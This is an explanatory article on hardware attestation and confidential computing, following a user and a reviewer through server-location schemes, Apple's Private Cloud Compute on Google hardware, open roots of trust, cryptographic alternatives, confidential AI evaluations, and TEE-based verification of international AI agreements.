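Ruth needs to know who could open a server, because anyone who can may be able to forge its reports or read its data. Large data centres offer real protection. The Ritual post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the results, so several people would probably know. But KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving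 a trace.

The guards at a data centre protect Ruth's data only if the data is there. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, and according to the Ritual post, anyone can run this firmware on a TDX server in a basement. The attestation report then looks the same as one from Google's data centre. The chatbot company knows where its machines are, but as *Proof of Cloud* observes, its users have no cryptographic way to confirm the location.

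Four schemes try to give them one.

**AMD's provider keys.** Amazon's SEV-SNP machines sign reports with cloud-specific keys, officially called Versioned Loaded Endorsement Keys, which Ruth's app can use to identify the cloud a report came from. The cloud company requests a key for a particular chip, and *TEE Anchor* notes that AMD appears to offer these keys only to cloud companies. According to Shen and Qin, the chip's own key protects the provider's key when it is sent to the machine, so the provider's key is no safer than the chip's. On a Milan processor, someone at the cloud company who had extracted the root secret might be able to take the provider's key as well.

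With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner of a machine, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement that links the machine's identity number to the owner's name. A verifier compares the number with the one Intel certified. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an IETF draft, sets out a format for these statements. Intel doesn't sign them, so a small hosting company can issue them as easily as a large cloud provider.

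Every statement must have an expiry date, because the format has no built-in way to withdraw one during the check. Intel's software defaults to five years, long enough for a server to be resold, and the draft recommends shorter periods. Resetting the machine also gives it a new identity number, so the old statement no longer matches. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announces the first version of a tool that reads the identity numbers.

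Data Center Execution Assurance, a design from *Proof of Cloud*, combines the processor's attestation with a second signed statement from a TPM, the security chip that records what a server loads. The cloud company certifies the TPM. The main danger is that someone could pair a genuine processor attestation from a basement server with a genuine TPM statement from Google. The design links the two through measurements that appear in both, so a verifier can tell whether they describe the same machine.

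The researchers built a prototype for Intel TDX on servers rented from Google. It doesn't yet work for SEV-SNP, which measures software only at launch. When a customer rents a whole server, the TPM can also attest to the hypervisor. A virtual TPM is cheaper to use but only as trustworthy as the hypervisor that provides it. If someone breaks the link, the customer still has the protection of ordinary attestation.

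***TEE Anchor***, published in September 2026, describes a scheme that resembles Intel's but works on several makers' chips. An organisation issues its own certificate for each machine's permanent identity number, and the verifier checks for the same number in the attestation evidence. The scheme works with SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, although the Arm test used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for the chip maker.

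A key stolen from an office server would fail this check, because the chip maker's certificate for that key belongs to a chip that the organisation never registered. But the verifier has to compare the number with the chip maker's certificate, because a forger can write any number in the report itself, much as old firmware could be reported to WhatsApp's app as new.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Measured overhead |
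|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP | No figure published with the comparison |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or someone acting for it | Intel SGX and TDX | No figure published with the comparison |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Prototype on Intel TDX | About 300 ms with a virtual TPM, 550 ms with a physical one |
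| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation that runs the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | About 5 ms |

*TEE Anchor* makes this comparison, but its figures measure different things. The larger ones are the time a TPM takes to sign a statement, while the 5 ms is the time needed to check existing certificates. On TDX, the extra check added 5.2 ms to ordinary verification, an increase of 36%. On SGX, where verification included a call to a remote service, it added 5.5 ms, or 4.5%. The gap in speed would also matter little for a chatbot, which would normally do either check once per connection. A user who waits several seconds for an answer would hardly notice half a second.

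### What the owner's signature is worth

None of these schemes stops the owner of a machine from opening it. Each one identifies an organisation, and Ruth must trust that organisation to guard its servers. *TEE Anchor* acknowledges that its guarantee depends on the organisation's physical security, and *Proof of Cloud* puts the data centre back inside the trusted computing base. These schemes therefore give the operator a smaller role in the chain of trust, from which confidential computing was supposed to remove it.

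How much this helps depends on who provides the signature. If the chatbot company rents its machines, the cloud host's signature is useful to Ruth. The company can no longer serve her from a compromised server in its office, and would have to persuade the cloud host to attack the host's own hardware. If the company runs its own data centres, as Meta does, the signature comes from the organisation she is worried about. It still protects her from a criminal using a key stolen elsewhere.

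*Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking a customer's server. This argument is persuasive for ordinary customers, but weaker if the attack leaves no trace, as researchers at KU Leuven believe, or if a government orders it. It also barely applies to a small hosting company with little reputation to lose.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, gives advice that follows from these limits. Besides the manufacturer and its suppliers, whom the technology doesn't aim to withstand, it considers three kinds of attacker:

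- **Another customer on the same machine.** Ordinary virtual machines should give adequate protection, but ANSSI recommends confidential ones as an additional layer.
- **An administrator of the host.** Confidential computing is the only hardware protection on the market. It helps only if the user attests all the software and designs it to treat everything from the host as hostile. Even then, ANSSI doesn't consider it secure enough against an administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.
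- **Someone with physical access, such as a malicious cloud company.** The chip makers exclude this attacker, so users should choose a cloud company they trust or run their own physically protected hardware.

As a rule of thumb, ANSSI recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where they are available, but not relying on them if the cloud company may be hostile. It says there are "too many known vulnerabilities to effectively guard against" when the attacker is active. It adds that confidential computing isn't enough on its own to meet one part of SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud companies.

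ANSSI values confidential computing as an extra layer of defence, although its main selling point is protection from the cloud company. It keeps an administrator from simply reading a customer's memory and makes other attacks more difficult. A determined administrator may still get through, and a company willing to tamper with its own servers has even more ways to do so. ANSSI's advice is sound where a customer can choose a trustworthy host.

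Ruth's position is different because she chooses a chatbot but not where it runs. If the company that runs it is the main threat and an independent cloud host guards the server, the host's physical control helps protect her, but only if her app can confirm that the host has the machine. ANSSI also asks cloud companies for open-source start-up firmware and, at a minimum, reproducible builds. These would help Omar check what the machine is running once Ruth knows where it is.

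### Networks that anyone may join

The loss of physical control matters most in networks that have no single operator. Some blockchain projects let any computer join if it can present a valid attestation report, and then trust it with secrets. The person who runs the computer usually has physical access to it, which is a situation chip makers exclude from their security guarantees.

Secret Network, which keeps users' contracts private, had one master key that all its machines shared, so compromising a single machine was enough to expose everyone's data. WireTap used a forged report to join the test network and received the secret seed. TEE.fail got the master key without forging anything, by taking a private key directly from one machine's protected memory.

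Adding operators makes this worse, although it is good for other purposes. Suppose that a network has 20 independent operators and each has a 2% chance of leaking the shared key. The chance that at least one leaks it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

If the same 20 operators all repeat a calculation to check the answer, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Adding operators therefore makes the result more reliable, but it also makes a secret they share less safe.

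The WireTap paper recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted members. According to the Ritual post, every network that published a response either already had other admission rules or introduced them. Secret Network now admits machines on Microsoft's cloud automatically, since Microsoft's certificate shows where they are, but other machines need a place on an approved list or a vote. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of projects, is building a shared register of chips and their locations. People visit a data centre to confirm that a machine is there, and additions need a majority vote. The register reduces reliance on any one owner's word, but inspecting every processor in person is slow and expensive.

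The Ritual post argues that endorsements like Intel's could make such networks partly open again, because any hosting company could vouch for its own machines. One reader found this contradictory, since the post had explained at length why TEEs fail against a determined attacker but then seemed to conclude, "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (GCE is Google's cloud.) The author replied that the attacks work when the attacker has the machine, and that a large cloud company prevents this, but conceded that a government with power over the cloud company remains a threat.

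Another reader questioned whether a network must admit everyone to be decentralised. A network whose members vet newcomers carefully can still spread control among more people as it grows.

TEEs still add protection under the proposal, contrary to what the first reader says, though the reader is right that users would have to trust the cloud companies again. Without a TEE, an administrator at the cloud company can copy a customer's data remotely. With a TEE and software that outsiders have checked, someone has to find a flaw or go to the server with an interposer. But a network that promised its users they would not have to trust any company would still be breaking that promise.

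## Ways to depend less on a single chip maker

Owners' signatures and registers of chips add parties that Ruth must trust. Other designs try to reduce how much she must trust each party. Some require signatures from several companies' chips before a phone sends any data. Others publish the hardware's design so that outsiders can inspect it. Cryptography could in principle let Ruth use a server without trusting its hardware at all.

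### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced a system that relies on several chip makers at once. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding requests, such as those needing complex reasoning, would run in Google's data centres. Until then, Private Cloud Compute had used only Apple's chips in buildings Apple controlled.

Suppose Ruth asks the new Siri to compare her blood test with last year's, and the request goes to one of these servers. The server contains security hardware from three companies:

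- **Intel's processor** runs a confidential virtual machine, using TDX.
- **Nvidia's GPUs** run the AI model under Nvidia's own confidential computing protection.
- **Google's Titan chip** sits between the server's stored firmware and the chips that load it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Titan gives the machine an identity and can block firmware that Google has withdrawn.

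Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It counts the host's operating system and firmware as part of the trusted computing base, and it promises to open them to the same inspection as the software inside the virtual machine. A separate confidential virtual machine with no outside input holds the attested keys, so an intruder who took over the software running the model would still have to break into that virtual machine to get the keys.

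Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. At least two roots of trust from independent vendors must support the software attestation for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* takes this to mean that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain of verification.

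Apple presented the system again later that month at an industry conference, where its security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI services from level 0 to level 3. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), level 0 relies on company policy, level 1 adds measured software in a closed environment, and level 2 adds public verification and non-targetability. Level 3 also requires defences against tampering in the hardware supply chain and against side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. The scale is a useful checklist, but Apple wrote it, so a high score isn't independent evidence.

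### When a second root of trust helps

Two roots of trust help most against forgery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal has a 0.1 chance of getting a usable signing key from each of two vendors. If Ruth's phone requires both signatures and the two thefts are independent, the chance of a successful forgery falls from 0.1 to

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The benefit shrinks if a single event could compromise both vendors. If the chance of such an event is 0.02, the total is

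0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so one government could try to compel all of them through legal orders. InfoQ quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that wouldn't bind Apple. A single attack can also work against several makers' chips, as TEE.fail did.

A second signature doesn't help if a chip that handles the data is itself dishonest. Ruth's question passes unencrypted through the Intel processor, and then the GPU computes on it. A back door in either chip could leak the question even if every attestation were genuine. If each chip has a 0.02 chance of containing such a back door, the chance that at least one does is

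1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04

If an attestation requires signatures from two chips, an attacker must forge both, so the two small probabilities of forgery multiply. If data passes through both chips, a flaw in either can leak it, so the probabilities of a leak roughly add. InfoQ's reading is therefore right about forged attestations but too optimistic about leaks.

Whether the two signatures are independent also depends on who the attacker is. Apple's announcement doesn't name the pairs of vendors. If one of the two signatures comes from Titan, Google already controls it, because Google designs the chip and runs the data centre. A dishonest Google could get the other without Intel's help by extracting a key from an Intel server, as the TEE.fail researchers did. A criminal outside Google would find it much harder to get both.

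The ledger closes part of this gap. If phones or Apple's systems refuse machines that aren't on it, Google can't secretly substitute another server and would have to tamper with a listed one. The ledger can't show whether somebody has opened a machine since Apple added it. Apple calls the ledger "cryptographically verifiable" but doesn't say in the announcement whether Omar will be able to read it or how a machine gets onto it.

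Extra hardware vendors don't protect Ruth from Apple, which still approves all the software her phone will accept. To guard against Apple, she still depends on the public log and the people who examine the releases.

### What Apple has delivered

The service is in use. *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reported on 6 July that some apps on iOS 26 already used Google's servers and that a prompt asked users for permission. Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*).

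Some people therefore used the servers when some protections may still have been missing. Apple had said in June that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview. It did not publish a schedule with that announcement, so those users could not tell from it which protections already applied to them.

In June, most of what Omar needs was still only promised. Apple said it would publish all the server software, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live servers through its bounty programme. It also promised to update its security guide later in the year. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe an open-source host stack that Google and Apple built for the service, but their post gives no release date for the code. The open host stack may be the most important of these promises,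 because closed host software was the main obstacle on the rented clouds that Eisoldt and colleagues examined.

Apple seems to have been slow to update its documentation. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, an automated record of changes to the guide's front page, shows the same version on 14 August and 21 October. No chapter title in a list that ConductAtlas captured earlier mentions Google Cloud. This is weak evidence, since Apple could have changed the text inside a chapter or published material elsewhere. EY's examination of Apple's controls doesn't help either, because the period it covered ended on 30 April, before the announcement.

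Outsiders therefore still rely mainly on what Apple and its partners say about the two roots of trust, the ledger, and the completeness of the protections. The design may well be the strongest of its kind, but Ruth had to decide whether to use it before Omar could check it.

### Pairing the processor with a TPM

Academic researchers have tried using the TPM already in many servers as a cheaper second root of trust. The TPM often comes from a different company than the processor, and a verifier could require signatures from both.

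Many designs described as combining a TEE with a TPM don't offer that independence. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) surveys several of them. The table adds what would happen if someone stole the processor's attestation key.

| Design | Where the TPM is | Does a second company's chip stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| eTPM and SvTPM | In software, inside an Intel SGX enclave | No |
| CoCoTPM | In software, protected by AMD SEV or SEV-SNP | No |
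| SVSM with temporary virtual TPMs | In software, inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | No |
| MATEE | In a separate chain of attestation based on a TPM | Yes, if the TPM is a separate chip |
| CCxTrust | In a physical chip, with software TPMs as an option | Yes, if the verifier insists on the physical chip |

Anyone who can forge the processor's attestation can also fake a software TPM, because that attestation is the only evidence that the TPM is genuine. Software TPMs are still useful for other purposes, such as storing disk encryption keys where the cloud host can't read them.

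CCxTrust lets two chips measure the system independently and combines their evidence into one report. Its prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP with a hardware TPM. Combining the reports made attestation 24% more efficient, while the protected TPM was about 16% slower than a standard one, so performance is not the main obstacle.

Shang and colleagues prove their protocol secure on the assumption that the processor's hardware and the TPM are both sound, and they exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE. Ruth wants a second chip in case one fails, but the proof doesn't cover that case. In practice, a thief with only AMD's key should still fail to fool a verifier that demands both signatures and can tell that they describe the same machine.

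CCxTrust also lets the server owner's certificate authority register the chips, so the system can check the processor's signature without going back through the manufacturer's certificates. That gives a hospital more control over its own servers. But if Ruth's chatbot company runs the authority, she has to trust the company to register only genuine chips.

A root of trust on a separate chip is also vulnerable to physical attack. Google Cloud explains that an attacker can bypass it by tampering with the slow connection between the chip and the rest of the machine. A root of trust inside the processor avoids that connection, but then the processor's maker manufactures both. Designers have to choose between independence from the chip maker and resistance to physical tampering. One possible compromise is to put a root of trust with an open design inside the processor.

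### Open firmware and open roots of trust

Omar can read the firmware code that Intel and AMD publish and check how it builds an attestation report and whether it handles hostile input safely. He can't install a corrected version on a server, because the chips accept only firmware their maker has signed. He also may not be able to rebuild the published code to confirm that the chip runs it, as CENSUS found with Intel's TDX module.

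Firmware also depends on circuits and permanent start-up code that both companies keep secret. If AMD had published that layer, reviewers might have noticed the weakness in its Milan chips before AMD sold them.

Caliptra lets outsiders inspect some of this lower layer. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project, which publishes the circuit design and firmware of a small root of trust that manufacturers can build into a larger chip. When the chip starts, Caliptra measures its code and settings and signs the result with a hardware-protected key. Omar can read the circuit description, simulate it and check for any way the key could leave the block.

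OpenTitan is a public design for a root of trust that can work as a standalone chip. Google Cloud lists it among the open-source projects that Google contributes to and uses in its hardware, and links it to Google's Titan chips. This doesn't prove that every circuit in a particular Titan chip comes from the public design.

If many manufacturers adopt Caliptra, more people will have a reason to inspect its published design, which reduces the chance of a fault. But the manufacturers' roots of trust will be less independent, because they will share any fault that remains. For example, a phone that requires signatures from both an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU gains less protection from forgery if the same faulty circuit protects both signing keys.

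Keystone goes further by making the TEE itself open source. Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) built it for RISC-V, a public standard for the instructions that a processor can run. A small program called the security monitor uses a standard feature of these processors to isolate an enclave's memory, then measures the enclave and signs a report. Omar can read and rebuild the monitor. If the processor's design is also open, he can read the design of the circuits that enforce the isolation.

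Keystone is easy to inspect, but it can't yet replace the hardware behind Ruth's chatbot. It doesn't protect an Nvidia GPU, and its basic version isolates memory without encrypting it. Someone who attached an interposer to the memory wires could therefore read the data directly, which is easier than the attacks on Intel and AMD.

### Checking that a chip matches its design

With an open design, Omar can read what a manufacturer says it built. To make the chip, engineers use software to turn the circuit description into a network of logic cells, arrange the cells and wires into a layout, and send the layout to a factory. Someone could alter the circuit at any of these stages. Omar can't simply repeat the process and compare the results, as he can with a program, because the software is usually proprietary and factories often share the details of their cells only under confidentiality agreements.

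An outsider can inspect the chip itself. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. One team had made 40 small changes to the files so that they no longer matched the chips. The other team found 37 of the changes.

The three misses were all on the most modern chip, whose features were nominally 28 nanometres. Current server processors have much smaller features. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. At that rate, it would raise more than 300,000 on a chip with a billion cells, and someone would have to investigate each one.

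Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed that a factory could sabotage a random number generator by changing only the impurities that control how parts of the silicon conduct. The wires and transistors keep their normal layout, so an ordinary comparison of images would miss the change. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, although this takes extra work.

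Detailed imaging also destroys the chip, so Omar can never examine the one that answers Ruth. He has to examine others and hope that they are the same. If a manufacturer altered one chip in 10,000 and he took apart 100 at random, his chance of finding an altered one would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

Infrared light passes through silicon, and the hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2023) has used it to photograph the inside of suitably packaged chips without damaging them. The images show large blocks, such as areas of memory, so they could expose a substituted chip or a large added circuit. They can't resolve individual transistors in a modern processor, so they could miss a back door that uses very few.

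Imaging is therefore better at making large-scale tampering risky than at clearing any one server, and it can't reveal a copied key.

### Cryptography in place of trusted hardware

With homomorphic encryption, Ruth's phone encrypts her question and keeps the key. If the server adds the encrypted forms of 3 and 5, it gets an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers. An AI model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run the whole model this way and return an encrypted answer.

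The difficulty with homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation it needs. In the usual schemes, each operation adds a little random noise to the encrypted data, and the server has to run a computationally heavy refresh before the noise destroys the result. The server also has to replace some of the model's functions with approximations that use only addition and multiplication. In 2024 Trail of Bits called homomorphic encryption "a big hope" for confidential machine learning.

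Multi-party computation divides the data among several servers. Suppose Ruth's blood sugar reading is 112. Her phone splits it into the numbers 640, 389 and 83, which add up to 1,112, or 112 once the thousands digit is dropped. In one common scheme, each of three servers gets a different pair of these numbers. No server can work out the reading alone, but any two could together. The servers can add values split this way without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for every word.

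With a zero-knowledge proof, the server commits to a particular model, computes the answer, and attaches a short proof that the answer came from that model. Ruth's phone can check the proof without seeing the model. This prevents the company from secretly substituting a cheaper or malicious model, but the server still reads her question while computing the answer.

| Method | Who could still read Ruth's question | Protection against a false answer | Example of the cost |
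|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody at the server, if the mathematics and the phone's software are sound | None without a separate proof | About 10 minutes for 128 tokens on a model with 110 million parameters (2024) |
| Multi-party computation | Any two of three servers, if they collude | Depends on the protocol | About 5 minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters (2023) |
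| Zero-knowledge proof | The server that computes the answer | Strong, for the model the server committed to | Under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (2024) |
| Confidential computing | Anyone who defeats the hardware or the attested software | Depends on the same hardware and software | Just under 1% more response time in Hazy Research's prototype (2025) |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The homomorphic figure comes from *THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, who used one GPU to run BERT, a small language model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. The multi-party figure comes from *PUMA*, by Dong, Lu and colleagues, who assume that all three servers follow the protocol. The proof figure comes from *zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang. The experiments used different models and machines, so the table gives only a rough comparison of the methods.

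At PUMA's speed, a 130-token answer (about 100 words) would take nearly 11 hours. An ordinary chatbot that writes 30 tokens a second would finish in under five seconds. These experiments are two or three years old and newer systems are probably faster, but a system would have to be 9,000 times as fast as PUMA to match that chatbot.

Multi-party computation also brings back the risk of collusion, because Ruth would have to trust that the companies running the separate servers won't combine what they hold. She would still be better protected than with confidential computing on one machine, because no single company or chip could expose her question. The servers could use processors from different makers, in different countries. Here the second company's honesty protects the data itself, which a second signature can't do.

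All of these methods still require trusting at least one chip maker. Ruth's phone handles her question before encrypting it and displays the answer, so she still depends on the phone's processor and software, as she did when the chatbot ran in a TEE.

Cryptography is already practical for narrower tasks. Apple's security guide describes private information retrieval, which lets its service fetch a record from an outside server without revealing which one. Suppose a server holds four records and a client wants the third. In a simple version, the client sends encrypted forms of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each record by the matching value and adds the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the third record. The server has to process all four, because skipping any would show that the client didn't want it. This much computation is manageable for a lookup, and the client doesn't have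 to rely on the server's hardware to keep its choice secret.

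## When the parties are rivals

Ruth wants protection in case her chatbot company is careless or dishonest, though she doesn't suspect it of anything in particular. Attestation is harder when each side holds a secret the other wants, or when each expects the other to break an agreement.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour try to keep their questions private, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being safe. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models tested. A tester who uses a model's API reveals the questions to its developer. Running a private copy of the model would avoid this, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models.

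In 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot that put both secrets into one TEE. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. The TEE was an Intel TDX virtual machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU, on Google Cloud. The procedure has six steps:

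1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree on how their code will fit together, if necessary by exchanging mock versions of the model and the test.
2. One of them starts the confidential machine. That party can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and compares the measurements with the software it expects.
4. Each side sends in its secrets over an encrypted connection. The owner sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the prompts and any scoring code.
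5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from any redacted passages, and approves it.
6. The machine runs the test only after both approvals, then releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data, so the new pilot was the first in which both sides had valuable secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues say the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

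### Approving code that nobody may read

The redacted passages in step 5 are a problem for AVERI, because a single hidden line could send the prompts to Google. Trask and colleagues begin their answer by observing that any program breaks down into operations too basic to be secret. The code that runs a model consists largely of calls to public libraries for operations such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers.

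The two sides therefore draw up an allow-list of functions that can't open a network connection or write data where it could leave the machine. A program inside the TEE confirms that the hidden parts of the code call only functions on the list. AVERI then knows the code can't send AVERI's prompts off the machine, but doesn't learn how the model works. The same method lets an evaluator hide its scoring code from the owner.

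An allow-list doesn't control what the result contains, so code that only does arithmetic can still copy a prompt into it. This is harmless if only AVERI receives the result, but not if Google does too.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* proposes putting each party's code in its own sandbox within the TEE. Before anyone uploads anything, the parties agree on a manifest that lists who takes part, which pieces of code may exchange data, and who gets which output. Software in the TEE signs the manifest with a key that the hardware's attestation covers, so each party can check it before sending its secrets. The evaluator doesn't need to know which functions the hidden code calls, because the sandbox lets that code send data only through the channels the manifest permits. The sandbox doesn't inspect what passes through those channels, so it can't stop code from hiding a prompt in an answer. The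 prototype, on an AMD processor, ran some tasks at nearly full speed and others at about half speed.

The pilot didn't meet the allow-list standard. Gemini depends on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. So part of the code ran without inspection or an allow-list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

### Google's several roles

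| Role in the pilot | Who filled it | What AVERI had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model | Google | That the uninspected code kept the prompts inside |
| Cloud host | Google | That nobody tampered with the server |
| Supplier of the operating system | Google | That the released system matched its public source code |
| Signing and checking the attestation | Google's services | That they reported the evidence honestly |
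| Chip makers | Intel and Nvidia | Their keys, circuits and firmware |
| Supplier of the software that manages the exchange | OpenMined | Little, if somebody reviews the public code |

The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because the builds require private signing keys as inputs. Secret Network had the same problem. In their general description of the method, Trask and colleagues say that anyone can rebuild every layer above the chip's firmware and that nobody has to trust a central verification service. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the pilot fell short on both.

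Everyone who wrote the paper works for an organisation that took part in the pilot, and half of them work for Google. They disclose the gaps candidly, but nobody independent has evaluated the pilot.

AVERI wants to hide the prompts from the cloud host itself, so the argument that the host would have to collude with a chip maker is weak here. Without help from Intel or Nvidia, Google, the host, could have put a leak in the uninspected code or had its own service approve a false report. It could also have opened the server, which was in its own data centre.

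The pilot does protect well against accidents. A developer that receives prompts through its ordinary interface may log them, and the logs may later end up in training data. In the pilot, the prompts went to a temporary machine that had no ordinary logging and that the parties shut down afterwards. The setup would also hinder a curious employee. But the paper claims "cryptographic guarantees" that the model's owner doesn't receive the prompts, which is too strong for a test in which the owner supplied so much of the system.

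Running the test on another company's cloud would help, provided AVERI checked Intel's and Nvidia's signatures itself. Google would then need an accomplice to tamper with the server or fake its attestation, but it would have to put its weights in a competitor's data centre. AVERI would still need some control over the hidden code, and evidence that the weights in the test were the ones serving Google's customers, such as a published hash that both sets of weights had to match.

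### Monitoring AI development

Governments may want similar evidence about AI development, such as proof that a data centre runs only approved models. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that TEEs could provide much of this evidence. Gloria Z wrote the essay as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

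The case rests on attested AI services that Apple, Meta and Google have already built because customers want privacy. The attested software could also enforce safety rules by passing every request through a filter and adding a summary of each job to a tamper-evident log. An auditor would check the attestation much as Lena's phone does and review the code, without reading anyone's conversations. Governments could then supervise private AI services without having to ban them.

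An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is even more optimistic. It calls confidential computing "probably enough to get us started with verification" and says that the approach in the 2024 trial could be applied at scale today.

Gloria Z raises more reservations about attestation. A monitoring scheme has to establish that a company's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the company has declared everything. Attestation helps with the first two but much less with the third, because each report covers only one virtual machine. The same server could run a second virtual machine with no filter or log, and the attested one couldn't detect it.

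A small omission can matter. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, but secretly diverts 1% of the capacity. That is equivalent to 100 GPUs:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The diverted capacity would perform 10²⁴ operations in under four months, reaching the strict training threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. Gloria Z suggests looking for undeclared work by measuring power use and network traffic, and by rerunning random samples of the declared jobs. Auditors could also give a GPU a timed calculation that it can finish only if the declared model is in its memory. Gloria Z sees no settled design for combining these signals into a tight enough limit on undeclared work.

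*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that GPU confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. The Gemini pilot used one GPU, and its write-up lists larger clusters as future work.

The biggest open question for Gloria Z is who makes and certifies the chips' keys. The essay says an international treaty that relied only on chip makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable. It also concedes that companies gain little from securing commercial products against a hostile state. Commercial demand may not solve even the software problems, since customers have put little pressure on developers to provide reproducible builds.

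### One side's chips in the other side's buildings

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train models above a certain size. China has a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, and offers attestation reports as evidence that it is complying.

| Step | How China could cheat | How the United States could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips and certifying their keys | No obvious way | Keep copies of keys, or build in a back door that leaks Chinese models |
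| Running the machines | Open a server and extract its key, or run forbidden work outside the attested software | Sign altered firmware that weakens the protection |
| Declaring the work | Leave out some machines or jobs | No obvious way |
| Checking the reports | Submit forged reports | Reject valid certificates, or forge a report that shows a violation |

Intel has no reason to help China deceive the United States, so collusion between the chip maker and the operator is unlikely. But China physically controls the machines, so it could extract their keys without Intel's help, as TEE.fail did.

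The United States could forge reports too, by ordering a company to certify a false key. Attestation would then settle very little in a dispute. China could say that the Americans had forged a report showing forbidden training, and the Americans could say that China had forged its reports if they all looked clean. Both claims would be technically plausible, because forged reports would also have valid signatures.

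The agreement would presumably bind the United States too, and China would be in a worse position when checking an American data centre. The operator and the chip makers would all be subject to American law, so China would have no independent party to rely on. Attestation from those chips alone would give China almost no assurance.

Better chips would take time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after production, and replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

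### What joint inspection can add

Inspectors from both countries could examine the machines, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Monitoring the factory wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and production. They propose several layers of checks carried out by neutral authorities.

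Inspection works better on simple devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using monitoring equipment with an open design that both sides have vetted, and taking apart a random sample of it. Inspectors can also watch who enters a building and whether anyone opens a server, which would make it much harder for China to extract a key.

The two countries could also share a small data centre for checking each other's claims. China would bring in the records of a training job, and the centre would rerun part of the job. In one version, the United States supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the result, while China controls the building and everything that leaves it, so it can stop the computers from sending its secrets abroad.

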